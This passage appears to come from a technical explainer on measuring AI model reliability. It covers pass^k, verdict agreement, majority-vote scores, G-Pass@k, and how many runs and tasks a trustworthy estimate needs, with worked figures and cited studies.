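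*Verdict agreement* is the share of cases on which every run returns the same verdict, whether right or wrong. It equals pass^k plus the share of cases on which every run returns the same wrong verdict. Chatrath and colleagues measured it for five systems, running each one three times on 148 cases. The results below convert their percentages into numbers of cases.

| System | Mean accuracy | Always correct | Mixed | Same wrong verdict every time | Always wrong, but verdicts varied |
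|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 95 | 27 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 90 | 32 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 94 | 25 | 20 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 88 | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 71 | 36 | 31 | 10 |

Pass^3 was 8 to 13 percentage points below mean accuracy for every system. The gap doesn't include the 14% to 21% of cases where a system gave the same wrong verdict all three times. GPT-5.6 Sol returned the same verdict three times on 116 cases, compared with 114 for GPT-5.5, but 28 of Sol's unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with 20 of GPT-5.5's. Someone who asked GPT-5.6 Luna three times and trusted unanimous answers would have accepted 102 verdicts, 31 of them wrong.

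Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the systems are mostly "*stably* wrong rather than randomly wrong", so asking again won't reveal the error. The counts support a slightly weaker claim. Repeated identical errors made up 53% to 64% of all wrong verdicts for four of the systems, but only 48% for GPT-5.5. Each system also had at least 25 mixed cases, where a second or third run could have revealed a problem.

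The mixed cases were hard to detect from average accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was almost the same in each of the three rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but it passed 30 of the 148 cases in some rounds and failed them in others.

A model is likely to repeat an error when the cause is how it reasons rather than chance in sampling a token. In one case from the full test, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but there was no record that the fluid had been tested for infection. The correct verdict was that data were missing. Thirteen of 16 systems answered yes or no instead, and seven of those ruled out infection without a test result. Each system ran the case only once, so these results don't measure repetition within a system, but they do show how a shared shortcut can produce the same mistake in many runs.

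Some of the repeated "errors" may be correct verdicts, because the answer key contains mistakes. Three models using detailed marking criteria set most of the key by majority vote. Clinicians reviewed a sample and agreed with 64 of 70 majority verdicts. In each of the other six cases, the clinician agreed with the outvoted model. The three voting models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had the fewest repeated wrong verdicts of the systems tested, perhaps partly because they helped write the key.

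The selection of cases also matters. The 148 cases include extra examples of the two indeterminate verdicts, and every system had its lowest pass^3 on one of those verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct all three times on only two of the 14 medically ambiguous cases and never correct on seven. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise measurement, but the result is a reason to investigate, and the overall gap would not have revealed it.

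### Gap, ratio or agreement?

Testers can summarise consistency as the gap between mean accuracy and pass^k, the ratio of pass^k to mean accuracy, or the rate at which two runs agree, meaning that both succeed or both fail. These measures react differently when the set of tasks changes. The table starts with Model A on its original tasks, then shows two cases that each add an equal number of tasks. In one case the model can never solve the added tasks, and in the other it always solves them.

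| Tasks | Mean accuracy | Pass^2 | Gap | Ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 80% | 64% | 16 points | 80% | 68% |
| With impossible tasks added | 40% | 32% | 8 points | 80% | 84% |
| With very easy tasks added | 90% | 82% | 8 points | 91% | 84% |

Model A is equally inconsistent on the original tasks in all three rows, but adding either kind of task halves the gap and raises agreement to 84%. The gap shows how many points of a published mean come from tasks that the model doesn't solve every time, but it can only be small when the mean is low or very high.

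Unlike the gap, the ratio isn't affected by impossible tasks, because they reduce both scores by the same proportion. The ratio is also the chance that, after a successful run on a randomly chosen task, the next k − 1 runs of that task will succeed too. In SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 and Minimax M2.5, both in the mini-SWE-agent harness, have almost identical gaps of about nine points, but their ratios are 76% and 39%. After solving a task once, GPT-5.4 is therefore about twice as likely as Minimax M2.5 to solve it in both of the next two runs.

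But the ratio ignores tasks the model never solves. A model that always solves 1% of tasks and never solves the rest has a ratio of 100%, the same as Model B. When the mean is low, the ratio also depends on few successes, so a different result on one task can change it a lot. The ratio also tends to favour models with a high mean. If p is the same on every task, the ratio is p^(k − 1), which rises with p even though there is no difference between tasks to measure.

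Agreement is the most direct measure of whether a user will get the same result twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines "outcome consistency" as whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails on the same task, and argues that inconsistent approvals or denials erode users' trust. This measure separates consistency from ability, so a very poor model can score well. If a model has a 5% chance of success on every task, two runs of the same task will have the same outcome about 90% of the time, nearly always because both failed. Comparing verdicts, as CliniCARE-Bench does, reveals repeated errors but requires answers that can be matched automatically, which is difficult for essays or code because two different answers may both be correct.

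The gap has less room to grow when the mean is very high or very low. Dividing the gap at k = 2 by the largest gap possible for the same mean corrects for this. The result is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between runs of the same task. It is 100% for Model A, 75% for Model C and zero for Model B. For Opus 4.8 on the hospital records it is about 31%, so most of the variation was between cases rather than between runs of the same case. This share also needs to be reported with the mean, since a model that always passes one task and always fails the rest would have a share of zero.

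None of these numbers identifies the tasks involved. After an update, a model might start solving ten tasks every time and stop solving ten others reliably, leaving pass^k unchanged. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* therefore counts the tasks that changed in each direction and applies McNemar's test, which checks whether the gains and losses are too unequal to be chance. The study's result tables give only the gains minus the losses. When k equals the number of runs, that difference is the change in pass^k multiplied by the number of tasks. Readers need both counts to tell whether gains and losses cancelled out or no tasks changed.

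## What does a majority-vote score hide?

A majority-vote score grades only the most common answer, so runs that gave a different answer don't lower it. A model can therefore score well even if many of its runs fail.

### From self-consistency to maj@k

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed voting to improve a model's answers without further training. The tester first shows the model a few worked examples that reason step by step. The model then answers the same question many times, with random sampling so that the reasoning varies. A program extracts the last line of each response, ignores the reasoning, and picks the most frequent answer. In an example about selling eggs, two of three responses reach $18 through different reasoning and the third contains a mistake, so the vote returns $18.

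Majority voting relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one response per question at temperature 0 and 74.4% with a vote over 40 responses. Voting can't help when the model hardly ever gives the correct answer. The smallest model in the study scored 0% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words, with or without a vote.

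Researchers now report voted scores as *maj@k* or *cons@k* (short for consensus), where k is the number of answers in the vote. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports both Maj@16 and Maj@32 for small models. Doubling the votes raised the untrained version of one model from 82.6% to 84.3% on GSM8K but lowered it from 20.7% to 20.2% on the science questions of GPQA. Other researchers use the vote as a baseline to improve on. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) takes a vote over 16 responses to each of 150 competition maths questions, then replaces the winning answer only if enough of eight further responses agree on a different one.

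Majority-vote scores can use different rules for which answer wins, and their names don't specify the rule. A *plurality* rule picks the most frequent answer, even if it has half of the votes or fewer, while a *strict majority* rule requires more than half. AISBench's *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios*, the documentation for an evaluation toolkit, defines cons@k as the share of problems on which more than k/2 answers are correct.

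AISBench also describes cons@k as a measure of stability and suggests it as the main score for uses such as medical diagnosis. But in its own worked example, a model answers four problems three times each and gets two, two, one and zero answers right. Cons@3 is 50%, because two problems have a correct majority. Pass^3 is zero, because the model didn't solve any problem all three times.

### The arithmetic of a two-answer question

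Suppose a model is asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a return qualifies for a refund, and each call gives the right answer with probability 0.8. In a vote of five calls, the right answer wins if at least three give it. Exactly three calls are right 20.48% of the time, exactly four 40.96% and all five 32.77%. The vote is therefore right 94.2% of the time, and in about two thirds of those cases at least one call was wrong.

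Larger votes move the two scores further apart, although the model stays the same.

| Calls, k | The vote is right | Every call is right (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 32.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 8.6% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 0.9% |

Voting can also rank models in the opposite order from pass^k. The invented Models A, B and C from the previous section all have a mean accuracy of 80%. If their tasks were two-answer questions, a majority vote over five attempts would score 94.2% for Model A, 84.1% for Model C and 80% for Model B. Pass^5 is 32.8% for Model A, 53.9% for Model C and 80% for Model B. Model A gains most from voting because all its failures fall on tasks that it usually gets right. Voting doesn't change Model B's score because Model B gives the same answer every time.

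A vote of three on a two-answer question succeeds with probability 3p² − 2p³. Averaged over tasks, its accuracy is three times pass^2 minus twice pass^3, which for Model A is 3 × 64% − 2 × 51.2%, or 89.6%. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, uses this relation to find the range of possible voted scores from two calls per question, which give pass^2 but not pass^3. The whole range lies above single-call accuracy if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. Model A meets this condition, with 32% of pairs split and 4% both wrong, but Model B fails it because none of its pairs are split.

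Liu also tested the method on two sets of language questions with two possible answers each. In one comparison, the model that was less accurate on a single call was more accurate after voting.

### When the right answer wins with 40% of the votes

Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win a plurality with less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a maths problem on 40% of calls and each of twelve wrong answers on 5% of calls. In 100 calls, the right answer will get about 40 votes and each wrong answer about five.

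*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a general bound for such cases. If K calls are independent, there are A possible answers, and the probability of the most frequent answer exceeds that of the runner-up by γ, the vote returns the most frequent answer with probability of at least

1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2).

Here A is 13 and γ is 0.35, so a vote of 100 calls is right at least 97.4% of the time. The bound is cautious, and the true figure is closer to 100%. But the chance that five calls in a row are right is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

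The strict majority rule gives a very different score on this problem, because more than half of 100 calls will be right only about 2% of the time. One paper could report a maj@100 near 100% and another a cons@100 near zero for the same model and problem, so readers need to know the voting rule as well as k.

If pass^n is high, the right answer must be the most frequent one, but the converse is false. In the maths problem above, the right answer is by far the most frequent, yet pass^5 is 1%. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which reports pass^n alongside majority-vote accuracy, is therefore wrong to state that pass^n is high if and only if the right answer is the most frequent one.

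### When voting makes a model worse

The bound applies to the most frequent answer whether or not it is right. Suppose a model answers a two-answer question correctly on 30% of calls. Taking a majority vote lowers the chance of a right answer to 16.3% with five calls and 2.6% with 21.

A test usually contains questions of both kinds, so its voted score can rise and then fall as k grows. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which the success probability is 0.8 on 60% of the questions and 0.3 on the other 40%. Mean accuracy is 60%. The score rises to 62.4% with three votes and 63.0% with five, then drops to 62.8% with nine and 61.0% with 21. It approaches 60% as k grows further, because very large votes are nearly always right on the first group of questions and wrong on the second. The score rises at first because the first group's success probability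 is further from 50%, so the gains there take fewer votes to appear than the losses on the second group.

The same pattern has appeared in real data. Liu cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the Codex team) in which GPT-3.5's majority-vote accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as they added more calls to the model.

The size of the winning answer's lead gives some warning of a wrong result. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) sorted 4,857 votes on reasoning questions, including repeat votes on the same questions, by the top answer's lead over the runner-up.

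| Lead of the top answer | Share of votes | The vote was right |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 5.3% | 40.9% |
| Under 25 points | 13.6% | 49.6% |
| 25 to under 50 points | 16.9% | 55.0% |
| 50 to under 100 points | 40.2% | 74.3% |
| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4% |

A majority-vote score gives a tied or narrow win the same credit as a unanimous one, so it hides the margin, which a product could use to send close votes to a person. Even unanimous answers were wrong one time in eight, which is consistent with the repeated wrong verdicts that Chatrath and colleagues found on hospital records.

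Agreement is a much weaker sign that an answer is right if the voters have talked to each other first. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) had several AI agents discuss medical questions until they agreed. When they agreed at once, 13.4% of the answers were wrong, but by the fourth round of discussion, 58.2% were. Agreement in the first round separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but agreement at the end did no better than chance, because the discussion stopped only when the agents agreed.

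### Two votes can disagree

The result of a majority vote is also random, so a second vote on the same question may have a different winner. If a model has a 0.8 probability of success on a two-answer question, two single calls disagree 32% of the time, and two five-call majority votes disagree 11% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, voting reduces disagreement only from 48% to 43%.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, measured this kind of disagreement in data from training language models. They collected 48 responses to each prompt, and a second model judged whether each response met each criterion in a marking scheme. They split the responses into six blocks of eight and compared the blocks' majority verdicts. For criteria met by between 10% and 90% of the responses, the majority verdicts of two blocks differed in 25.5% to 31.7% of cases,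 depending on the dataset.

These votes were on whether responses met a criterion, not on final answers, and blocks of eight can tie, so the rates may not apply to maj@8 on a maths test. They do show that eight runs are often too few to settle an uncertain case. The instability was hard to see across all the criteria because most were nearly always met or nearly always missed. The correlation between two blocks' pass rates was at least 93.6% over all criteria, but only about 71% over the uncertain ones.

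Much of the problem comes from narrow majorities. At a success probability of 0.8, about a quarter of five-answer votes split three to two, so one different answer could have reversed the result. *STABLEVAL* (2026) makes a similar point about panels of human annotators. When a single vote decides even one item, choosing a different subset of annotators can change that item's label and the ranking of AI systems with close scores.

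Extra votes also don't remove an influence that all the votes share. *Judged in Company* (2026) studied models that grade several items in one prompt, where the verdict on an item can change depending on which other items are in the batch. Voting over three orders of the same batch left 71% to 76% of the changes seen with single verdicts. Voting over nine orders left 52% to 60% and took nine times as many model calls as a single verdict. Reordering averages out the effect of an item's position, but the other items in the batch are the same for every vote.

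### G-Pass@k: choosing how many runs must succeed

*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts pass^k and the majority rule on one scale with a metric called *G-Pass@k*. The tester chooses a threshold τ (tau) between 0 and 1, and a group of k runs passes if at least that fraction of them succeed.

Let m be τ × k, rounded up to a whole number. With n runs of a task and c successes, the score for that task is

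G-Pass@k at τ = the sum, for j from m to k, of C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k).

Each term is the share of groups of k that contain exactly j successes. C(c, j) counts the ways to choose the successes and C(n − c, k − j) the ways to choose the failures. The tester then averages the scores over tasks, as with pass^k.

For example, suppose a model succeeds in six of ten runs and k is 5. There are 252 groups of five.

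| Threshold τ | Successes needed | Groups that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 of 5 | 252 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 186 | 73.8% |
| 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 66 | 26.2% |
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 6 | 2.4% |

At the lowest thresholds, G-Pass@k equals pass@k, and at τ = 1 it equals pass^k. On a two-answer question with an odd k, τ = 0.5 gives the expected majority-vote score. If k is even, success in exactly half the runs is enough at that threshold, so eight successes in 16 runs count as a pass under G-Pass@16 but not under AISBench's rule. Liu and colleagues also use "G-Pass@k" without a threshold for the version in which every run must succeed, which explains why G-Pass@k is another name for pass^k in the Scorio library.

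A single summary figure, *mG-Pass@k*, combines the thresholds above one half:

mG-Pass@k = 2/k × the sum of G-Pass@k at τ = i/k, for i from k/2 + 1 (with k/2 rounded up) to k.

For k = 16, this is the average of eight scores, from "at least nine successes" to "all 16". It equals the expected number of successes beyond eight, divided by eight, so a model gets credit for each success above half. The formula works properly only for even k. With k = 5, it adds two scores and multiplies the sum by 2/5, so even a perfect model gets 80%.

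Liu and colleagues tested models on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems, running each problem 48 times and using k = 16. The models are now old, but the results show how much the threshold matters. The table comes from a later revision of the paper, which added DeepSeek R1.

| Model | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
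| OpenAI o1-mini | 76.3% | 67.3% | 48.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.9% | 47.3% | 31.0% |
| Mistral Large | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was 16.5 points ahead of Mistral Large when half of the runs were enough, but 1.9 points behind when all 16 had to succeed. Scores dropped more steeply on harder problems. On questions from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, o1-mini's score fell from 62.2% to 15.6%.

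Liu and colleagues' claim that scores fall even at the "at least half" threshold, compared with one response at temperature 0, is true of most models in their table but not of the strongest. Five of the six models trained for long step-by-step reasoning scored higher at that threshold. DeepSeek R1, for example, went from 81.1% to 83.6%. The lenient threshold raises strong models' scores in the same way as a vote does.

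Researchers have since used the measure outside mathematics. *SafeLawBench* (2025) applied G-Pass@5 with a threshold of 0.6 to questions about law and safety, and found that models with unpublished weights scored highest. It presents the score as a measure of stable reasoning, which it calls crucial to safety. But at this threshold, a model can get full credit for a question even if two of its five answers are wrong. Sequent-Prover reports threshold scores next to pass^n, so readers can see both the lenient and the strict result.

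### When the product itself votes

A majority-vote score is the right measure for a product that itself uses voting. If the product calls a model five times and shows the customer only the winning answer, a score for single calls would understate how well the product works.

The company would still want to know whether the product is right every time, so it should calculate pass^k on the voted answers. On a two-answer question with a success probability of 0.8, a majority vote of five calls is right 94.2% of the time. The chance that five such votes are all right is 0.942⁵, or 74%, compared with 32.8% for five single calls. Voting takes 25 calls instead of five, however, and about a quarter of these five-vote series still contain a wrong answer. On a question with a success probability of 0.3, voting would reduce the chance of five right answers in a row from 0.24% to 0.01%.

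To measure pass^k for a majority-vote system, a tester has to repeat the whole vote. Forty calls per question give eight separate votes of five calls each, enough to estimate up to pass^8. A single vote per question gives only the system's mean accuracy, however many calls the vote uses.

Testers can get a steadier estimate of that mean by reusing each answer in many votes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of how models classify legal documents, took twelve recorded answers for each item and averaged the result of a strict majority vote over all 220 possible groups of three. This works for the mean, but many of the groups share one or two answers and so tend to agree. Counting them as independent runs would make pass^k look too high.

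### Tasks without an answer to vote on

Because voting counts matching answers, Wang and colleagues limited self-consistency to questions whose final answer comes from a fixed set. They suggested it could extend to free-form text with a good way to tell whether two responses agree or contradict each other.

A tester can still calculate a majority score for free-form responses by checking each one against the answer key and counting the passes. AISBench's formula for cons@k uses only these counts, and its documentation lists code generation among the suitable tasks. But the score doesn't measure the accuracy of any vote a product could run. If three of five programs pass hidden tests and all five are different, cons@5 counts the task as solved, although a user without the tests can't tell which three pass.

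Majority voting is also harder to use with agents that change records. In a test, each of five runs can have its own copy of a shop's database, and a program could compare the five final states and keep the most common one. A live shop has only one database, so voting works only for decisions made before the agent changes any records. The agent carries out the remaining steps once, and pass^k for the whole job must also include failures in those steps.

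## How many runs does a trustworthy pass^k need?

A pass^k score can be wrong because the tester ran each task too few times or because the test contains too few tasks. Extra runs fix only the first problem. The number of runs needed depends on whether the tester wants to describe one task, one benchmark or all work of a certain kind.

### The error from 100 tasks

Suppose a tester runs each of 100 tasks three times, and the model succeeds every time on 49 of them. Pass^3 is then 49%. Because n = k, each task scores either 1 or 0. If a task picked at random scores 1 with probability q, its score has a variance of q(1 − q). The average over M independently chosen tasks therefore has a *standard error*, or typical distance from the true value, of

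√(q(1 − q)/M) = √(0.49 × 0.51/100) = 0.05.

That is 5 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches about two standard errors to each side, so it runs from 39% to 59%.

The same formula works for any k when n = k. Li and colleagues ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of them every time, and GPT-6 Astra solved 231. Each model's pass^20 has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the 2.0-point gap between them would have a standard error of 3.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

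A comparison between two models is more precise when both attempt the same tasks. Suppose a second model always solves 55 of the 100 tasks above, six more than the first. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 7.1 points. But if the second model gained 12 tasks that the first didn't always solve and lost six that it did, the models differ on only 18 tasks, and accounting for this lowers the standard error to 4.2 points. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* applies McNemar's test to such gains and losses. Here, a split at least as uneven as 12 to six would occur by chance 24% of the time, so the tester still can't say which model is more reliable.

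### Separating runs from tasks

The 5 points combine luck in the runs with luck in the choice of tasks. To separate them, Milletarì and Kundu arrange results in a hierarchy. Runs belong to tasks, and tasks belong to scenarios, such as hotel bookings or insurance claims, that share tools and starting records. For mean accuracy on M tasks with n runs each, they derive

variance = (variance of p between tasks)/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(nM).

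More runs shrink only the second term. If the tester only wants to know how the model does on these particular tasks, the second term is the whole error, and enough runs can make it as small as needed. If the tasks represent a wider range of work, the first term remains even when the tester knows every p exactly. The same steps apply one level up, with scenarios in place of tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu also give the exact variance of the subset formula for one task:

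variance = the sum, for r from 1 to k, of C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)).

The formula compares two groups of k runs picked from the same n runs. The fraction is the chance that they share exactly r runs. If the groups share no runs, every run in both succeeds with probability p^(2k). Sharing r runs raises this to p^(2k − r), because fewer different runs have to succeed. For a task with p = 0.8, n = 10 and k = 8, the standard error is 30 percentage points and the true value is only 16.8%. The score is therefore useful only as an average over many tasks.

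When n is much larger than k, nearly all the error comes from pairs of groups that share one run. The percentage error in p^k is then about k times the percentage error in p, so overestimating p by 1% overestimates p^8 by about 8%. Extra runs therefore help pass^k more as k grows.

The table applies the formulas to a hypothetical test of 100 tasks drawn from a population in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Standard errors are in percentage points.

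| Score | True value | These tasks, 8 runs | These tasks, 40 runs | All such work, 8 runs | All such work, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 50% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Pass^3 | 25% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Pass^8 | 11.1% | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Going from eight runs to 40 reduces the error for these specific tasks by a factor of 2.2 for mean accuracy and 2.9 for pass^8. The error in estimates for all tasks of this kind falls by only 8% for mean accuracy, but by 27% for pass^8.

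If the aim is to describe a wider range of work, adding new tasks is better than repeating the same ones more often. Using the 4,000 runs to try 500 tasks eight times each would reduce the standard error of pass^8 to 1.4 points. But good tasks take time to write and check, and a tester who uses somebody else's benchmark can usually only add runs. Neither more tasks nor more runs will help if the tasks are unlike the work that the model will do.

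Claims about individual tasks need the most runs. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks. The observed success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, but only 46 of those 97 changes had an approximate 95% interval that excluded zero.

### Why the bootstrap should resample tasks

Treating every run as independent makes the reported error much too small. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, 20 tasks with 20 runs each gave a mean of 48.25%. The standard error was 2.5 points when all 400 results were treated as independent, and 7.3 points when they were grouped by task. A twentieth run of a task slightly improves the estimate for that task but gives no information about tasks the test left out.

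The *bootstrap* estimates error by resampling the real data many times. For pass^k, the tester draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. The tester keeps all the runs of every task drawn and recalculates pass^k. After repeating this several thousand times, the tester reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

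Drawing individual runs of each task with replacement would make pass^k too high because, like the shortcut formula, it can count one success several times. Pooling runs from all tasks before drawing would make it too low, because pooling erases the differences between tasks and moves pass^k towards the mean success rate raised to the power k.

*terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, resampled tasks for a public ranking of agents that use a computer's command line. It weighted all tasks equally because the number of runs per task varied widely. The top two agents were statistically tied.

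*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against confidence intervals based on the normal distribution, such as the "two standard errors" rule, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a model solves all ten tasks in a test on every run, the rule gives an interval of 100% to 100%. A bootstrap gives the same interval because every resampled dataset is also perfect. When n = k, the tester can instead use the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for a count of successes, which is 69% to 100% in this example.

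### What a perfect record proves

The same false certainty affects single tasks. The variance formula requires the true p, which the tester doesn't know and usually replaces with the observed rate, c/n. If a task's runs all succeed or all fail, c/n is 1 or 0 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that neither outcome shows that the true probability is exactly one or zero. For GPT-6 Astra on the business tasks, this method would give a standard error of zero for 378 of the 507 results.

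Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 20 runs. If its true success rate p were 86%, this would still happen about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the tester can't rule out a rate as low as 86%. At that rate, the model would succeed eight times in a row only about 30% of the time.

In general, n successes in n runs put the lower limit for p at 0.05^(1/n), and the lower limit for p^k at 0.05^(k/n).

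| Runs, all successful | Lowest p at 95% confidence | Chance of eight successes in a row at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.9% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 74.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 30.2% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 61.9% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 78.7% |

To show with the same confidence that eight runs in a row will all succeed at least 90% of the time, a tester would need 228 runs of that task without a failure.

*Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, offers another way to avoid the false zero. Its method starts with a spread of possible values for the success probability, p, and narrows it as results come in. If every value of p is equally likely at the start, 20 successes in 20 runs give a mean estimate for p of 21/22, or 95.5%, and a 72% chance that the next eight runs all succeed. With so few runs, both figures depend noticeably on the starting spread.

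Other tasks in the same test can give a better starting point. If GPT-6 Astra had a p of 0.86 on every business task, only about 25 of the 507 tasks would have perfect records. Since 231 did, p must be well above 0.86 on most of those 231, although the tester can't tell which ones are the exceptions.

### Why pass^8 can't come from two runs

The subset formula works only up to k = n. For larger k, pass^k depends on features of the model that can't be determined from the data, however many tasks there are.

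Model C, from the earlier section on the gap between mean accuracy and pass^k, always solves half of its tasks and solves the others with probability 0.6. An invented Model D solves 80% of its tasks with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.4. With two runs per task, both models would on average succeed twice on 68% of tasks, once on 24% and never on 8%. Even a million tasks would not distinguish them at two runs each, although pass^8 is 50.8% for Model C and 34.5% for Model D.

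With n runs per task, a large enough set of tasks determines pass^1 through pass^n, but does not generally determine any later score. Singh and Singh (2026) prove this for pass@k in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, and the result also holds for pass^k, by swapping successes and failures. An exception is when mean accuracy exactly equals pass^2, because every task must then have a p of 0 or 1, and all later scores are the same.

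With a mean of 80% and a pass^2 of 68%, pass^8 must still be between 25.6% and Model C's 50.8%. A model would score 25.6% if it solved 16 of every 17 tasks with probability 0.85 on each run and never solved the other.

Singh and Singh measured the same difficulty in real data from 10,000 runs of Llama-3-70B on each of 128 maths problems. The chance that 1,000 runs of a problem would all fail averaged 3.1%. Knowing the exact pattern of successes in 16 runs per problem would only place that average between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 runs, the range was 3.08% to 3.19%.

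A simpler limit uses only the share of tasks with no failures. From an inequality in Singh and Singh's paper, again with successes and failures swapped, when k is larger than n,

(pass^n)^(k/n) ≤ pass^k ≤ pass^n.

The invented test with 200 tasks and five runs each had a pass^5 of 55%, so its pass^8 lies between 38% and 55%. Allowing for the limited number of tasks widens this range to roughly 31% to 62%. The same inequality improves on the 30% figure for perfect records. GPT-6 Astra's pass^20 of 45.6% implies a pass^28 of at least 33.3%. Tasks that have succeeded 20 times in a row therefore have, on average, at least a 73% chance (33.3/45.6) of succeeding eight more times, before allowing for sampling error.

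### Assuming a shape: the beta distribution

To get one number instead of a range, a tester has to assume how p is distributed across tasks. A common choice is the *beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Depending on their values, the curve can have one hump, lean to one side or pile up at both ends. Its mean is α/(α + β), and

pass^k = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

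Each factor is the chance that the next run succeeds on a task whose earlier runs all succeeded. For the results that Models C and D share, the first factor must be 0.8 and the second 0.68/0.8, or 0.85. Solving the two equations gives α = 2.4 and β = 0.6. The next factors are 0.88, 0.90 and 0.914, and the formula works for any k.

| Score | Model C | Beta forecast | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
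| Pass^2 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Pass^3 | 60.8% | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Pass^8 | 50.8% | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| Pass^20 | 50.0% | 25.1% | 9.7% |

The forecast for pass^3 is accurate for both models, but at k = 20 it is half of Model C's score and more than twice Model D's. A beta curve also has no tasks with a p of exactly 1, so its pass^k always falls towards zero as k grows, while Model C's stays at 50%.

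Fitting the curve to the observed success rates would add another error. Even if every task had the same p, five runs per task would produce rates such as 60%, 80% and 100%, and the fitted curve would show differences between tasks that are only noise. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) instead fits a *beta-binomial* model to the numbers of successes, which accounts for chance in the runs. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, also pool information across tasks to estimate pass@k when there are few runs.

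*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) extended this approach to pass^k and allowed a mixture of up to four beta curves. The paper tested the method on 104 model-benchmark combinations with 80 runs per task, hiding most of the runs and comparing the forecasts with estimates from all 80. With ten visible runs, the average error for pass^60 was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut formula. But the subset formula was more accurate on average when k was no larger than the number of visible runs, so the paper recommends that formula in this range and the fitted curves only for larger k.

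Even a better forecast can be imprecise. For pass^60 and two related scores on 30 competition maths problems with five runs each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, though they contained the 80-run estimate for all 20 models. The intervals don't account for the risk that the chosen mixture is the wrong kind of curve.

That risk can be large. Singh and Singh fitted a single beta curve to results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One problem was extremely hard for Llama-3-70B, which solved each of the others more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve can't represent one isolated problem, and the curve's forecast for the chance of 1,000 failures in a row was more than 85 times lower than the bottom of the plausible range. On the three other sets of results, the forecast was 4.5% to 29% above the top of the range. Fitted curves are useful when more runs would cost too much, but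 a tester can't know in advance whether the forecast will be too high or too low, and a curve that matches the observed runs well can still give a wrong forecast.

### When runs share a hidden condition

All these calculations assume that runs of a task are independent once p is fixed, which may not be true. For example, a busy server could cut off long answers in every run made during the same hour.

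*Measuring the Unmeasurable* analyses runs that share such a hidden condition. If the condition varies from one set of k runs to the next and the average chance of success is p, the chance that all k runs in a set succeed is greater than p^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is lower than the usual formula gives.

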